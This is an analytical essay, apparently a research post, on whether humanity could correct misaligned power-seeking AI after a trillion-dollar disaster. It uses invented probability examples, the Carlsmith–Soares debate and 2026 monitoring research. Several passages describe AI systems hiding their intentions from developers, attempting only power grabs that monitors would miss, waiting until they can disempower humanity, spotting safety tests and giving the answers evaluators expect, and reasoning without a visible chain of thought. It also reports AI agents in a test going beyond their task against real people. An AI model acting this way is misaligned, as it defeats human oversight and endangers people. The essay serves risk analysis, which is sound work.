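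The researchers developed the scenario using a few of these models, so the rates are not a fair ranking. But all twelve models tended to override instructions, while secrecy was mostly confined to one. That gives some support to Aschenbrenner's doubts about correlated deception. It is much weaker evidence against correlated misalignment in APS systems, because developers might succeed to different degrees in aligning today's models and all fail to align far more capable ones.

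### What premise 3 leaves open

Premise 3 is only a threshold, and correction depends on how far beyond it the world is.

One way to measure the difficulty of alignment is by the number of years between the first dangerous APS systems and safe ones that can compete with them. A delay of either three or thirty years could make premise 3 true, but temporary defences are much more likely to last three years than thirty. In the invented example below, two forecasters agree on how often correction fails after each delay, but disagree about how common each delay is among worlds where damage reaches a trillion dollars.

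| Delay before safe systems can compete | Chance that correction fails | Share of worlds, first forecaster | Share of worlds, second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 years | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| 30 years | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| Weighted average chance of failure | | 38% | 59% |

Both forecasters could give premise 3 a probability of 40% and premise 4 a probability of 65%, condition perfectly, and still differ by 21 percentage points on premise 5.

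The premise is also about how much harder safe systems are to build than unsafe ones. Carlsmith was uncertain about this difference and, separately, about how hard safe systems are to build in absolute terms. If the difference exists only because unsafe systems are very easy to build, a lasting repair may be possible once a disaster makes people willing to do what it requires.

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith both gave premise 3 a probability of 40%, but they disagreed about how misaligned the systems would be. Aschenbrenner wrote that the vast majority of his 40% came from scenarios with "subtly misaligned" systems, such as one that maximises economic output and somewhat neglects the arts. Carlsmith expected the systems that disempower humanity to have objectives much further from what people want.

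Aschenbrenner's and Carlsmith's figures for premise 5 are not directly comparable, because Aschenbrenner mostly left subtle misalignment out of his 20% and counted only disempowerment that would be catastrophic, which is partly the subject of premise 6. Multiplying the probabilities for premises 5 and 6 gives a fairer comparison. After a trillion dollars of damage, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20% × 50% = 10% on Aschenbrenner's figures and 40% × 95% = 38% on Carlsmith's.

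## How greater capability makes correction more likely to fail

A trillion dollars of damage would also be evidence that the systems responsible are very capable, because people can usually stop a weak system before it does much harm. Premise 1 implies much less about capability, because its threshold is deliberately low.

A forecaster who supposes that premise 4 is true should expect AI systems to be more capable than they would otherwise expect, and more capable systems are harder to correct. Carlsmith gave the premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because misaligned systems might have limited capabilities or pursue only short-term objectives, which would limit the damage. If the damage happens anyway, those limits probably didn't hold.

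The inference is weaker if many systems cause the damage. Premise 4 is about total damage, so twenty-one separate failures costing $50 billion each would satisfy it. They would show that misaligned systems are common and that people keep failing to stop them, but no single system would need to be able to cause more than $50 billion of damage.

### Few systems in between

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If so, most systems that could make premise 4 true could also make premise 5 true.

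An invented scale shows how much the width of the band matters. Suppose that the most capable misaligned system is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, where 0 is the weakest APS system, and that doing a trillion dollars of damage takes a capability of 5. If disempowering humanity takes 7, the share of damaging systems that can do it is

(10 − 7) / (10 − 5) = 60%.

If it takes only 5.5, the share is

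(10 − 5.5) / (10 − 5) = 90%.

The forecaster would have put these chances at 30% and 45% without assuming any damage. Assuming that the damage occurred doubles them to 60% and 90%, because it rules out the lower half of the scale. But these are only the chances that a system could disempower humanity. It might not try, or people might stop it in time.

Soares expects a narrow band because small improvements in the quality of thinking can greatly change what it achieves. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. For some purposes, a million hours of thinking by a six-year-old might be useless, while the same amount by a 14-year-old would be enough. AI developers might take years to reach the six-year-old's level and then pass the 14-year-old's in a weekend.

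Carlsmith replies that new technologies often start out poor and improve gradually. The aeroplanes of 1903 flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years before any could cross the Atlantic. But he finds the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing, and thinks a tenfold increase in a model's size might plausibly bring a large jump in the quality of its thinking.

They also differ on what it takes to disempower humanity. Soares thinks the main obstacle is high-quality thinking, since a sufficiently intelligent system could invent powerful technologies and hire people over the internet to do physical work. Carlsmith agrees that advanced biotechnology, molecular machines and almost unlimited hacking ability would be unusually dangerous. Without these capabilities, he finds it harder to describe how a system could take over through persuasion, economic success or conventional weapons. On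 the invented scale, Soares would put the threshold for disempowerment close to 5, and Carlsmith has reasons to put it higher.

A narrow band would also make some hopeful scenarios unlikely. Carlsmith imagines a rogue system that kills 50 million people before humanity regains control through an extreme effort, and he expects the world to respond very strongly. Soares accepts that such a disaster might change people's attitudes, but he doesn't expect one because too few systems would be able to do that much harm without being able to do more.

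### What a narrow band would do to Carlsmith's numbers

This argument prompted Carlsmith to consider changing his probability for premise 5, though he gave no new figure. Elsewhere in the same exchange, he suggested several things that might connect the premises: a fast take-off, or one that leaves a single actor far ahead; general incompetence in civilisation's response; and the possibility that Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky is right about AI in general.

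Raising the probability of premise 5 need not raise the overall risk. Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a 5.4% chance of disempowerment and an 8.1% chance of trillion-dollar damage without disempowerment. If he accepted the narrow band and raised premise 5 from 40% to 80%, most of that 8.1% would have to move to other outcomes, and the effect on the overall risk would depend on which ones.

If disempowering humanity is easier than he thought, those worlds end in disempowerment. The chance of reaching the damage stays at 13.5%, and the chance of disempowerment doubles:

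13.5% × 80% = 10.8%.

If instead a trillion dollars of damage is harder to do than he thought, those worlds never reach it. The chance of disempowerment stays at 5.4%, and the chance of the damage falls to

5.4% / 80% = 6.75%.

The probability of premise 4 would then fall from 65% to about 32%. Soares clearly means that disempowerment is easier, since he also considers premise 4 very likely, but a narrow band doesn't by itself show that disempowerment is easier.

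The size of the band also depends on the threshold for damage. Soares says a trillion dollars is not that much money these days and offers to use ten trillion instead. If causing that much damage took a capability of 6 on the invented scale, and disempowerment still took 7, then 75% of damaging systems could disempower humanity, rather than 60%. But fewer systems would reach the higher damage threshold, so the chance of having one that could disempower humanity would remain 30%.

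### How fast capability grows

The calculations so far treat the system's capability as a random draw. But capability grows over time, and the first system able to do a trillion dollars of damage may act well before anyone builds one that can disempower humanity. Gradual progress therefore weakens Soares's argument, because even if few levels of capability lie between the two thresholds, AI could remain at those levels for a long time.

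The time available to respond is the gap between the thresholds divided by the speed of progress. The table assumes that the first failure happens as soon as a system reaches 5.

| Capability needed to disempower humanity | Share of damaging systems that have it, if capability is a random draw | Time to respond at 1 unit a year | Time to respond at 8 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 90% | 6 months | About 3 weeks |
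| 7 | 60% | 2 years | 3 months |
| 9 | 20% | 4 years | 6 months |

If the threshold is 7, people have two years to respond in the slow case and three months in the fast case, so fast progress has much the same effect as a narrow band.

The losses may also take time to accumulate. If they take three months to reach a trillion dollars, the most capable systems go from 5 to 5.25 in the slow case and to 7 in the fast case. In the fast case, humanity would already face systems that could disempower it by the time premise 4 came true.

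Carlsmith uses the word *take-off* for the transition from a level of AI capability somewhat above today's to a much higher and riskier one. A fast take-off happens in a short time, a discontinuous one happens much faster than past trends would predict, and a concentrated one leaves one actor far more capable than everyone else. These don't have to occur together. For example, a take-off could be fast but still follow those trends, with many developers close to one another in capability.

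Carlsmith argues that a fast take-off makes correction harder because people have less time to learn from failures and respond, and society is more disrupted. A small lead in time also becomes a larger lead in capability. On the invented scale, a developer or rogue system one month ahead of its rivals leads by less than 0.1 units in the slow case and about 0.7 in the fast one. Carlsmith still sees a serious risk without a fast take-off, because failures could slowly get worse in full view if nobody finds an affordable way to align the systems.

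Take-off speed plausibly affects the chances of both premises 4 and 5, because a fast take-off also leaves less time for early warnings to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. Suppose slow and fast take-offs are equally likely at the outset, and the premises have the following invented chances.

| | Slow take-off | Fast take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a trillion dollars of damage | 30% | 60% |
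| Chance that correction then fails | 20% | 80% |
| Share of worlds that reach the damage | 33% | 67% |

A forecaster who gave both kinds of take-off equal weight would put the chance of failure at 50%. With the correct weights, it is

(33% × 20%) + (67% × 80%) = 60%.

This matters for Carlsmith's 40% estimate because part of his hope rests on slow progress. If fast take-offs cause the damage more often than slow ones do, then the damage, once it has happened, is evidence that progress was fast, and that hope should count for less.

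Soares thinks AI's contribution to AI research could decide whether the final, dangerous period lasts three months or three years, but that survival depends much more on how well prepared people are when it begins, since three years would hardly help if a solution would take ten. Carlsmith is more hopeful about what people could learn, because he expects them to spend years working with systems advanced enough to reveal the real problems. Weaker AI systems could also help with the research during those years.

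The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, judged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid gains in capability had already outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing advanced systems.

### Fewer warnings from more capable systems

Slow progress gives people time to respond, but they must also know there is a problem. Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as systems become more capable, even if alignment has not improved. A more capable system can better predict what behaviour people are looking for and which attempts to gain power they would detect.

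Suppose a misaligned system has 100 opportunities a year to gain power, and people would stop it on 95 of them. A weak system can't tell which five would work, so it tries 20 at random. On average, people catch 19 and miss one. A more capable system with the same objectives recognises most of the opportunities that would fail and tries only six, of which people catch two and miss four.

The developers would see caught attempts fall from 19 to two, while successful ones rose from one to four. Better alignment could also cause that fall, so they couldn't tell from it alone whether the system had become safer. Carlsmith warns that people might conclude that they had fixed the problem, or that the earlier misbehaviour had come from a lack of intelligence. He compares this to how adults easily spot young children's lies but might not spot those of adults much cleverer than themselves.

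The period of open misbehaviour might be very short. Carlsmith notes that understanding the benefits of power may be closely related to understanding how to avoid getting caught. If so, systems could start hiding their intentions soon after they first have a reason to seek power, even if AI capability rises gradually overall.

This could close the gap on the invented scale without a fast take-off. A system that reaches 5 but foresees that people would stop it might wait until it reaches 7. The first trillion-dollar failure would then come from a system that can already disempower humanity. Waiting is also risky for the system, because its developers may replace it before it acts. So how many systems would wait depends partly on how long they expect to remain in use.

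The damage could also directly cause further failures. Carlsmith points out that misaligned systems may behave well long after deployment because the risk of getting caught is still too high. If other systems disrupt society badly enough, that risk falls and the waiting systems have more reason to act. A trillion-dollar failure would then make disempowerment more likely even if forecasters learned nothing new about capability from it.

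### Monitoring in 2026

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the *monitorability* of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) considered this method promising but imperfect, and warned that it might not last.

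Monitoring has become less reliable since. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported, reassuringly, that models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken as AI develops. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reported that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

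One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, the hardest mathematics problems that earlier models could solve without written working would take a strong student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also without written working, solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after their initial training, meaning they predicted text better, were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Later stages of training could also give models more control over what they wrote. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, although it calls its measures of these two abilities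 imperfect proxies for monitorability.

These findings fit the idea that capability is a shared cause, because the same improvement that makes a model better at its work also makes one kind of oversight less informative. But they concern what models can do, and a model that can reason without writing may have no misaligned aims to hide. AISI measured how well models can control their written reasoning by explicitly asking them to leave things out, and 凤凰网 notes that the institute gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

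Awareness of testing comes closer to what Carlsmith predicted. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when people are testing them and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Good test results from such models are therefore weaker evidence of alignment. Mills (2026) points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor, which would make it harder to check whether they are safer.

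Developers may be able to slow this decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and monitoring improved for all three. It is unclear whether this would work on much more capable systems, or whether developers would use it if it made their models slower or more expensive.

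Warnings have continued. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents went beyond their task during a cybersecurity test and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access controls and introduced real-time monitoring. It resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident. People noticed this problem and responded to it, but the damage was far less than a trillion dollars.

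### Limits on capable systems

Carlsmith also cautions against inferring too much from high capability. An AI system can be better than humans without being able to do everything that is physically possible. Even a system that far outperforms the best individual experts may not outperform the best human organisations, which have advanced technology and perhaps aligned AI systems.

An APS system also doesn't have to excel in every important domain. One that did a trillion dollars of damage by hacking might be poor at persuasion, military strategy or running factories. A single capability scale doesn't capture these differences. In the example where 60% of damaging systems reach 7, suppose the scale measures hacking and only half of the systems that reach 7 have the other skills needed to disempower humanity. Then only 30% of damaging systems could do it.

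Such a system might try to acquire the missing skills, but Carlsmith notes that this can take computing power, data and real-world trial and error. New technology may require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and large facilities are hard to hide. These needs would slow the system down and give people more chances to notice it.

Defenders will have better tools too. By the time APS systems exist, Carlsmith expects the world to have much better ways to detect and contain dangerous AI behaviour than it had in 2021, some of them based on AI. On the invented scale, better defences raise the capability needed to disempower humanity. Suppose that this threshold starts at 7 and rises by half a unit a year. If AI capability grows by one unit a year, a system at 5 needs four years to reach the threshold instead of two:

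2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 years.

If capability grows by eight units a year, the same defences add only about six days to the three months. To keep up with a fast take-off, defences would have to improve about as quickly as the systems they are meant to stop. AI systems would probably have to do much of the defensive work, which again depends on alignment.

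## What could weaken or reverse the dependence

A trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI would be evidence that alignment is hard and that the systems are very capable, both of which make correction more likely to fail. But the damage would also frighten people, and governments may then accept measures they would have rejected before. If the response is strong enough, humanity could end up safer than it was before the disaster.

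### Restraint after earlier scares

Carlsmith thinks humanity may well see and contain AI failures of increasing severity, such as AI systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale. Each failure could change the rules, markets and safety standards that developers face, making the next one less likely. He calls this a corrective feedback loop.

His evidence is that humans have sometimes held back from technologies they seemed to have good reasons to pursue. They retreated from nuclear power after accidents, although he suspects this did more harm than good. In 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further and be used more than they had by 2021. Societies have also refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical rather than technical reasons. In his replies to Soares, he adds that some kinds of incompetence can help, because people distrust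 strange new technology and may react very strongly to small accidents, as they have with self-driving cars.

Human cloning is a weak precedent for AI because governments and companies lost little by giving it up, whereas premise 2 is that the incentives to use APS systems are strong. Nuclear weapons are a closer match on incentives, but restraint was partial, since the great powers kept their weapons even though most countries never built any. Partial restraint may not be enough for AI if a single reckless developer can cause a disaster.

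Carlsmith also gives climate change as a discouraging precedent. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. AI disasters might be more sudden than climate change and easier to blame on a particular cause, which would help. But he can imagine nearly every cautious developer knowing that the most capable systems are prone to seek power, while less cautious ones use them anyway. Competition would then push the cautious developers to follow.

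### Would people waste the warning?

Soares expects society to squander any warning it gets about AI. He describes the coronavirus as a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and bets that it will not lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research. In this research, scientists make viruses more infectious or dangerous to study them. He expects AI to be much harder to restrain because it has visible benefits and enormous business interests behind it, while he thinks gain-of-function research has doubtful benefits and only a handful of academics to defend it. Researchers could also explain away an AI failure by saying that the system was too stupid to know better.

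Carlsmith finds the comparison with gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but he thinks some disasters would be impossible to explain away. In his example, a rogue AI kills 50 million people with a biological weapon, and humanity stops it only by measures such as turning off the entire internet. He can easily imagine research bans and intense international coordination after that, with countries threatening to bomb anyone who builds a large enough computing cluster. Soares grants that this case might change enough minds but doubts it would ever happen.

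They therefore disagree more about whether humanity would ever survive an unmistakable attack than about how people would respond to one. Premise 4 could also be met by many separate failures that add up to a trillion dollars of damage, with experts arguing about the cause of each. People might then respond more as they did to the coronavirus.

The precedents for restraint are also stronger evidence against premise 4 than against premise 5. If small failures provoke an adequate response, the damage never reaches a trillion dollars. The cases where it does are disproportionately those where people ignored the earlier warnings or couldn't act on them. A forecaster impressed by society's record with nuclear power should therefore lower the probability of premise 4 first, and be more careful about lowering that of premise 5.

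### Surviving a disaster is better news than having one

In Carlsmith's example of the 50 million deaths, humanity has already regained control. Premise 4 requires only that the damage happens, so it also covers worlds where the same systems go straight on to disempower everyone.

In the three-world example, 460 of 1,200 imagined worlds reach a trillion dollars of damage, and humanity eventually loses control in 325 of those. The table divides these losses of control, again with invented figures, into those that follow directly from the first disaster and those that come from a later failure.

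| | Easy | Middling | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds that reach the damage | 20 | 120 | 320 | 460 |
| Humanity loses control in that disaster | 1 | 20 | 240 | 261 |
| Humanity recovers from it | 19 | 100 | 80 | 199 |
| Humanity recovers, but loses control in a later failure | 0 | 16 | 48 | 64 |

Before any disaster, the chance that humanity loses control is 27%. The news that the damage has happened raises it to 71%. If people then learn that humanity has recovered from the disaster, it falls to

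64 / 199 = 32%.

Recovery is good news partly because it is evidence that alignment is not hard. Alignment is hard in 70% of the worlds that reach the damage, but in only 40% of those that recover from it.

The 32% is still slightly above the original 27%. But if the disaster frightened people into reforms that halved the number of later losses, the chance of losing control after a recovery would fall to 16%. Humanity would then be safer after surviving the disaster than it was at the start.

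This would affect premise 5 much less, because that premise is conditional on the damage, not on recovery from it. Halving the later losses would reduce the probability of premise 5 from 71% to 64%. Even if the reforms prevented every later loss, the probability would still be 57%, because lessons from the first disaster come too late for the 261 worlds it destroys. If most damaging failures would be fatal at once, as Soares thinks, the reforms would help even less.

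The division is less sharp when the damage builds up over many incidents. By the time the total reaches a trillion dollars, humanity will have recovered from most of them, which is encouraging, but it will have failed each time to prevent the next one.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the *Conditional Trees* study, has asked people directly how a disaster would change their estimates. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers familiar with the field, and the eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, debating online and talking in pairs. By the end, the median estimated chance of AI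 causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

One question was about "escalating warning shots" by 2030. The first event had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. Participants answered once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if these warning shots happen and if they don't, and the answers to two related questions.

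| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots | 1 hour | 17% | 23.4% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots | 10 minutes | 37% | 23.3% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| A single disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 10 minutes | 32% | 22% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
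| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 10 minutes | 30% | 17.8% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

In the one-hour version, the concerned group's risk estimate is about a quarter lower if the disasters happen, the opposite of what the dependence alone would suggest. But in the ten-minute version their estimate is more than 50% higher if the disasters happen, and answers to the two related questions also suggest a higher risk. The one-hour answers probably deserve more weight, since people had time to think and the researchers had clarified what would count. Still, each figure is the median of a small group, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the "if not" figures from other answers instead of asking for them. It is therefore unclear whether this group would be more or less worried overall after such disasters.

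The sceptics' risk estimate rises in every row, by a factor of thirteen in the one-hour version. This is probably because the two groups would learn different things from the same event. Sceptics doubt that AI will become this dangerous so soon, so a large disaster would refute part of their view. The concerned group already expects dangerous AI, so it would mainly learn that the danger became visible early, that humanity had survived to 2030, and that governments had a reason to act.

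Some participants' comments support this. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what it would mean if evaluators found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. One concerned participant thought such a finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean dangerous AI was closer, and couldn't say which mattered more. Another put the risk at about 25% if humanity survived a year of economic growth above 15%, because powerful AI would probably have existed by then without killing everyone. During the study, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the reactions of governments and the public as a reason. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly because of these reactions, though no disaster had occurred.

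These answers are not direct estimates of premise 5. The larger of the two warning shots could do as little as 1% of the damage in premise 4, and a terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon would count as a warning shot even if no AI was misaligned. The researchers also defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so if AI took permanent control of a large and prosperous human population, premise 5 would be true but their definition would not be met.

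*Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin and colleagues, reports a less hopeful result for a different kind of warning. The experts considered extinction more than twice as likely if AI caused "administrative disempowerment", a category separate from deaths or damage to property. The figure is very uncertain because only four to six experts answered each question. The researchers suggested that such a warning might not provoke a useful response, or might be particularly hard to recover from. If so, the two studies may not conflict, because people are free to respond once an attack ends, while a loss of administrative control weakens the institutions that would have to respond.

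### Links that exist only in our uncertainty

Some apparent shared causes may not be causes. Carlsmith called the ease of alignment "pretty uncorrelated", "in a metaphysical sense", with the quality of society's response and with how soon advanced AI arrives. The difficulty of giving a machine the right objectives is a technical fact with no obvious effect on the competence of governments. The best link he could find was "epistemically-flavored", meaning that it lies in what we know rather than in the world. His example was that Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general.

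A coin shows how such a link works. Suppose a player thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and one toss has no effect on the next. The player should give heads a 75% chance on the first toss. If it lands heads, the player should give heads an 83% chance on the second, because the first result makes it more likely that the coin is two-headed.

Now suppose that a forecaster is undecided between two general pictures of AI. On the gloomy picture, alignment has a 90% chance of being hard and society has an 80% chance of responding badly. On the hopeful picture, both chances are 30%. Within each picture, the two are independent. The forecaster's overall probability of a bad response is 55%. If alignment turns out to be hard, the gloomy picture becomes 75% likely, and the probability of a bad response rises to

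(75% × 80%) + (25% × 30%) ≈ 68%.

The estimate for premise 5 should include this increase, even though the difficulty of alignment didn't cause society to respond badly. A probability describes what a forecaster should believe given the evidence, and the evidence now favours the gloomy picture, so staying at 55% would mean ignoring it. A forecaster who was already certain of either picture would have no reason to change the estimate.

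The difference matters to anyone trying to reduce the risk. If researchers made alignment easy, society wouldn't become any better at responding to disasters. Rosenberg and colleagues make a similar distinction when they interpret their forecasts. A new AI law might itself reduce the risk, but the fact that a government felt the need to pass it could be a sign of danger. They believe most participants took both into account, so a higher estimate after an event doesn't mean the participants thought the event itself was harmful.

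Soares uses the epistemic link to argue for higher probabilities. If the first few stages that someone named in advance come true, he says, the reasoning behind the whole list was probably right, so the later stages deserve more confidence. Carlsmith agrees. But how confidence should change depends on what happened and which view predicted it best. Soares expects few trillion-dollar disasters that stop short of killing everyone, so such a disaster would count against that part of his view.

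The effect could be large. Suppose that a forecaster who knows only that the damage has happened thinks Soares's picture and a rival one equally likely. On his picture, humanity recovers from 10% of such disasters, and on the rival picture from 60%. If humanity does recover, the probability of Soares's picture falls from 50% to

10% / (10% + 60%) ≈ 14%.

The damage alone may therefore make the gloomy picture more credible, and recovery from it may do the opposite.

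### When people can see that alignment is hard

Hard alignment could even improve the response, if people recognise the difficulty in time. Developers who see their systems misbehave repeatedly have a reason to delay deployment, and governments have a reason to require them to. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects that if progress is gradual, people will notice the problem and presumably won't "plough ahead" with systems that keep failing.

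In the three-world example, 80% of the hard worlds reach a trillion dollars of damage. The table shows how the estimates change if that share falls because people recognise the difficulty and take more care, with everything else unchanged.

| Share of hard worlds that reach the damage | Chance that correction fails, given the damage | Chance that humanity loses control overall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 27% |
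| 40% | 60% | 15% |
| 10% | 41% | 6% |

Caution would have to keep nearly all the hard worlds away from disaster to cancel the effect of the dependence on premise 5. The conditional probability falls to about 42%, the result of weighting all three kinds of world equally, only in the last row. But the overall risk falls much faster. It nearly halves when the share of hard worlds where the damage occurs is halved.

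Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how careful people would be. Carlsmith expects long delays between building a system and using it widely, mainly because of regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology. He also thinks that the head of an AI company would react strongly to seeing a system plan to kill everyone. Soares predicts that the company would retrain the system until such plans stopped appearing, and ignore warnings that only the appearance had changed. Or it might knowingly deploy an unsafe system because a government had already stolen a copy and was using it more recklessly. Carlsmith finds that last case easy to imagine. People also have to notice a problem before they can respond to it cautiously, and more capable systems may be better at hiding it.

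The 2026 incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic led to some caution on a very small scale. The institute's tighter controls limited what AI agents could reach but did not change their objectives. Anthropic's work on removing training tasks that encourage misbehaviour comes closer to addressing the cause. Both organisations responded to failures they could see, which fits the hopeful argument. But neither had to give up a profitable product or persuade a rival to stop, so the incidents are poor evidence of what would happen under the strong incentives in premise 2.

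## Combining the causes into one estimate

Alignment difficulty and AI capability each affect both how often a trillion-dollar failure happens and how often correction then fails. To account for this, a forecaster can group possible worlds by alignment difficulty and AI capability, make a separate estimate for each group, and add up the results.

### An example with two causes

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that premises 1 and 2 are true, and that alignment has a 40% chance of being hard and a 60% chance of being moderately difficult. Suppose also that the most capable misaligned systems are equally likely to be far above human level or near it. Assume for now that difficulty and capability are independent. The two levels of difficulty and two levels of capability give four kinds of world. For each, the forecaster estimates the chance that premises 3 and 4 come true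 and the chance that correction then fails.

| Alignment, capability | Share of all worlds | Chance that premises 3 and 4 hold | Share of all worlds that are of this kind and reach the damage | Share of the worlds that reach the damage | Chance that correction then fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, far above human | 20% | 60% | 12% | 41% | 90% |
| Hard, near human | 20% | 40% | 8% | 28% | 45% |
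| Moderate, far above human | 30% | 20% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Moderate, near human | 30% | 10% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 29% | 29% | 100% | |

If the forecaster weights the failure rates by how common each kind of world is at the start, the average is 45%. With the correct weights, as in the three-world example, it is

(41% × 90%) + (28% × 45%) + (21% × 50%) + (10% × 10%) ≈ 61%.

With these figures, alignment difficulty accounts for about two thirds of the 16-point rise. A forecaster who revised only their view of alignment would reach 56%, compared with 50% for one who revised only their view of capability.

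Among worlds where the damage occurs, alignment difficulty and AI capability are also slightly linked. Systems are far above human level in 60% of those worlds where alignment is hard and 67% of those where it is moderate. When alignment is less difficult, the damage is more likely to be explained by very capable systems.

Combining the example with Carlsmith's probabilities for premises 1, 2 and 6 gives an 8.7% chance of existential catastrophe. Using 45% for premise 5 instead would give 6.4%.

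### When the causes go together

Hard alignment and high capability may not be independent. For instance, a method that aligns weak systems might fail on much stronger ones, so alignment could be harder in worlds where capability is far above human level. Suppose the four kinds of world have shares of 30%, 10%, 20% and 40%, in the order of the table. Alignment is still hard in 40% of worlds and capability is far above human level in half of them, but the two now tend to occur together.

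The shares that reach the damage become 18%, 4%, 4% and 4%, or 30% in total. The chance that correction fails, given the damage, is

(18% × 90% + 4% × 45% + 4% × 50% + 4% × 10%) / 30% = 68%.

The average over all worlds rises only from 45% to 45.5%. A forecaster could therefore judge each cause correctly on its own, condition on the damage, and still be seven points too low by missing the link between the causes. Including the link raises the overall chance of catastrophe to about 10%.

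High capability could instead go together with easier alignment. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects assessments that Open Philanthropy requested of Carlsmith's report. One reviewer, David Wallace, suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system at all. If so, developers might reach very high capability mainly in cases where they also understand alignment. With shares of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, the chance that correction fails falls to 54%.

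### What 95% would require

Suppose that correction always fails when alignment is hard and capability is far above human. In the version with independent causes, this raises the estimate only from 61% to 65%. To reach 95%, the other three kinds of world would need an average failure rate x such that

41% + (59% × x) = 95%,

which makes x about 91%. In the example their average is 41%. A forecaster could reach 95% by making failure certain in two of those three kinds and 52% likely even where alignment is moderate and systems are near human level.

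Letting hard alignment and high capability go together helps only a little, since the other three kinds would still need to average about 88%.

### The reviewers' estimates

The same arithmetic applies to groups of forecasters who disagree. Of the twelve reviewers whose comments are public, ten gave usable figures for both alignment difficulty and correction. The other two were Soares, who combined premises 4 to 6 into one estimate, and an anonymous computer scientist, who gave no figure for alignment difficulty.

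| Reviewer | Alignment is hard (premise 3) | Correction fails (premise 5) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 71% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 50% | 32.5% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 64% | 45% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
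| David Wallace | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Average | 50% | 55% | 34% |

Reviewers who think alignment is more likely to be hard also tend to give a higher probability that correction would fail. The correlation is 0.81, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Thorstad's very low answers account for some of this, but the correlation is still 0.68 without him.

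Multiplying the two averages gives 28%, while averaging the ten products gives 34%. Neither number is a forecast of anything in the argument, because both leave out premise 4. The gap is proportionally larger when the first five premises are all included. Multiplying the five averages gives a 6.6% chance that AI disempowers humanity, while averaging the reviewers' individual products gives 10.9%.

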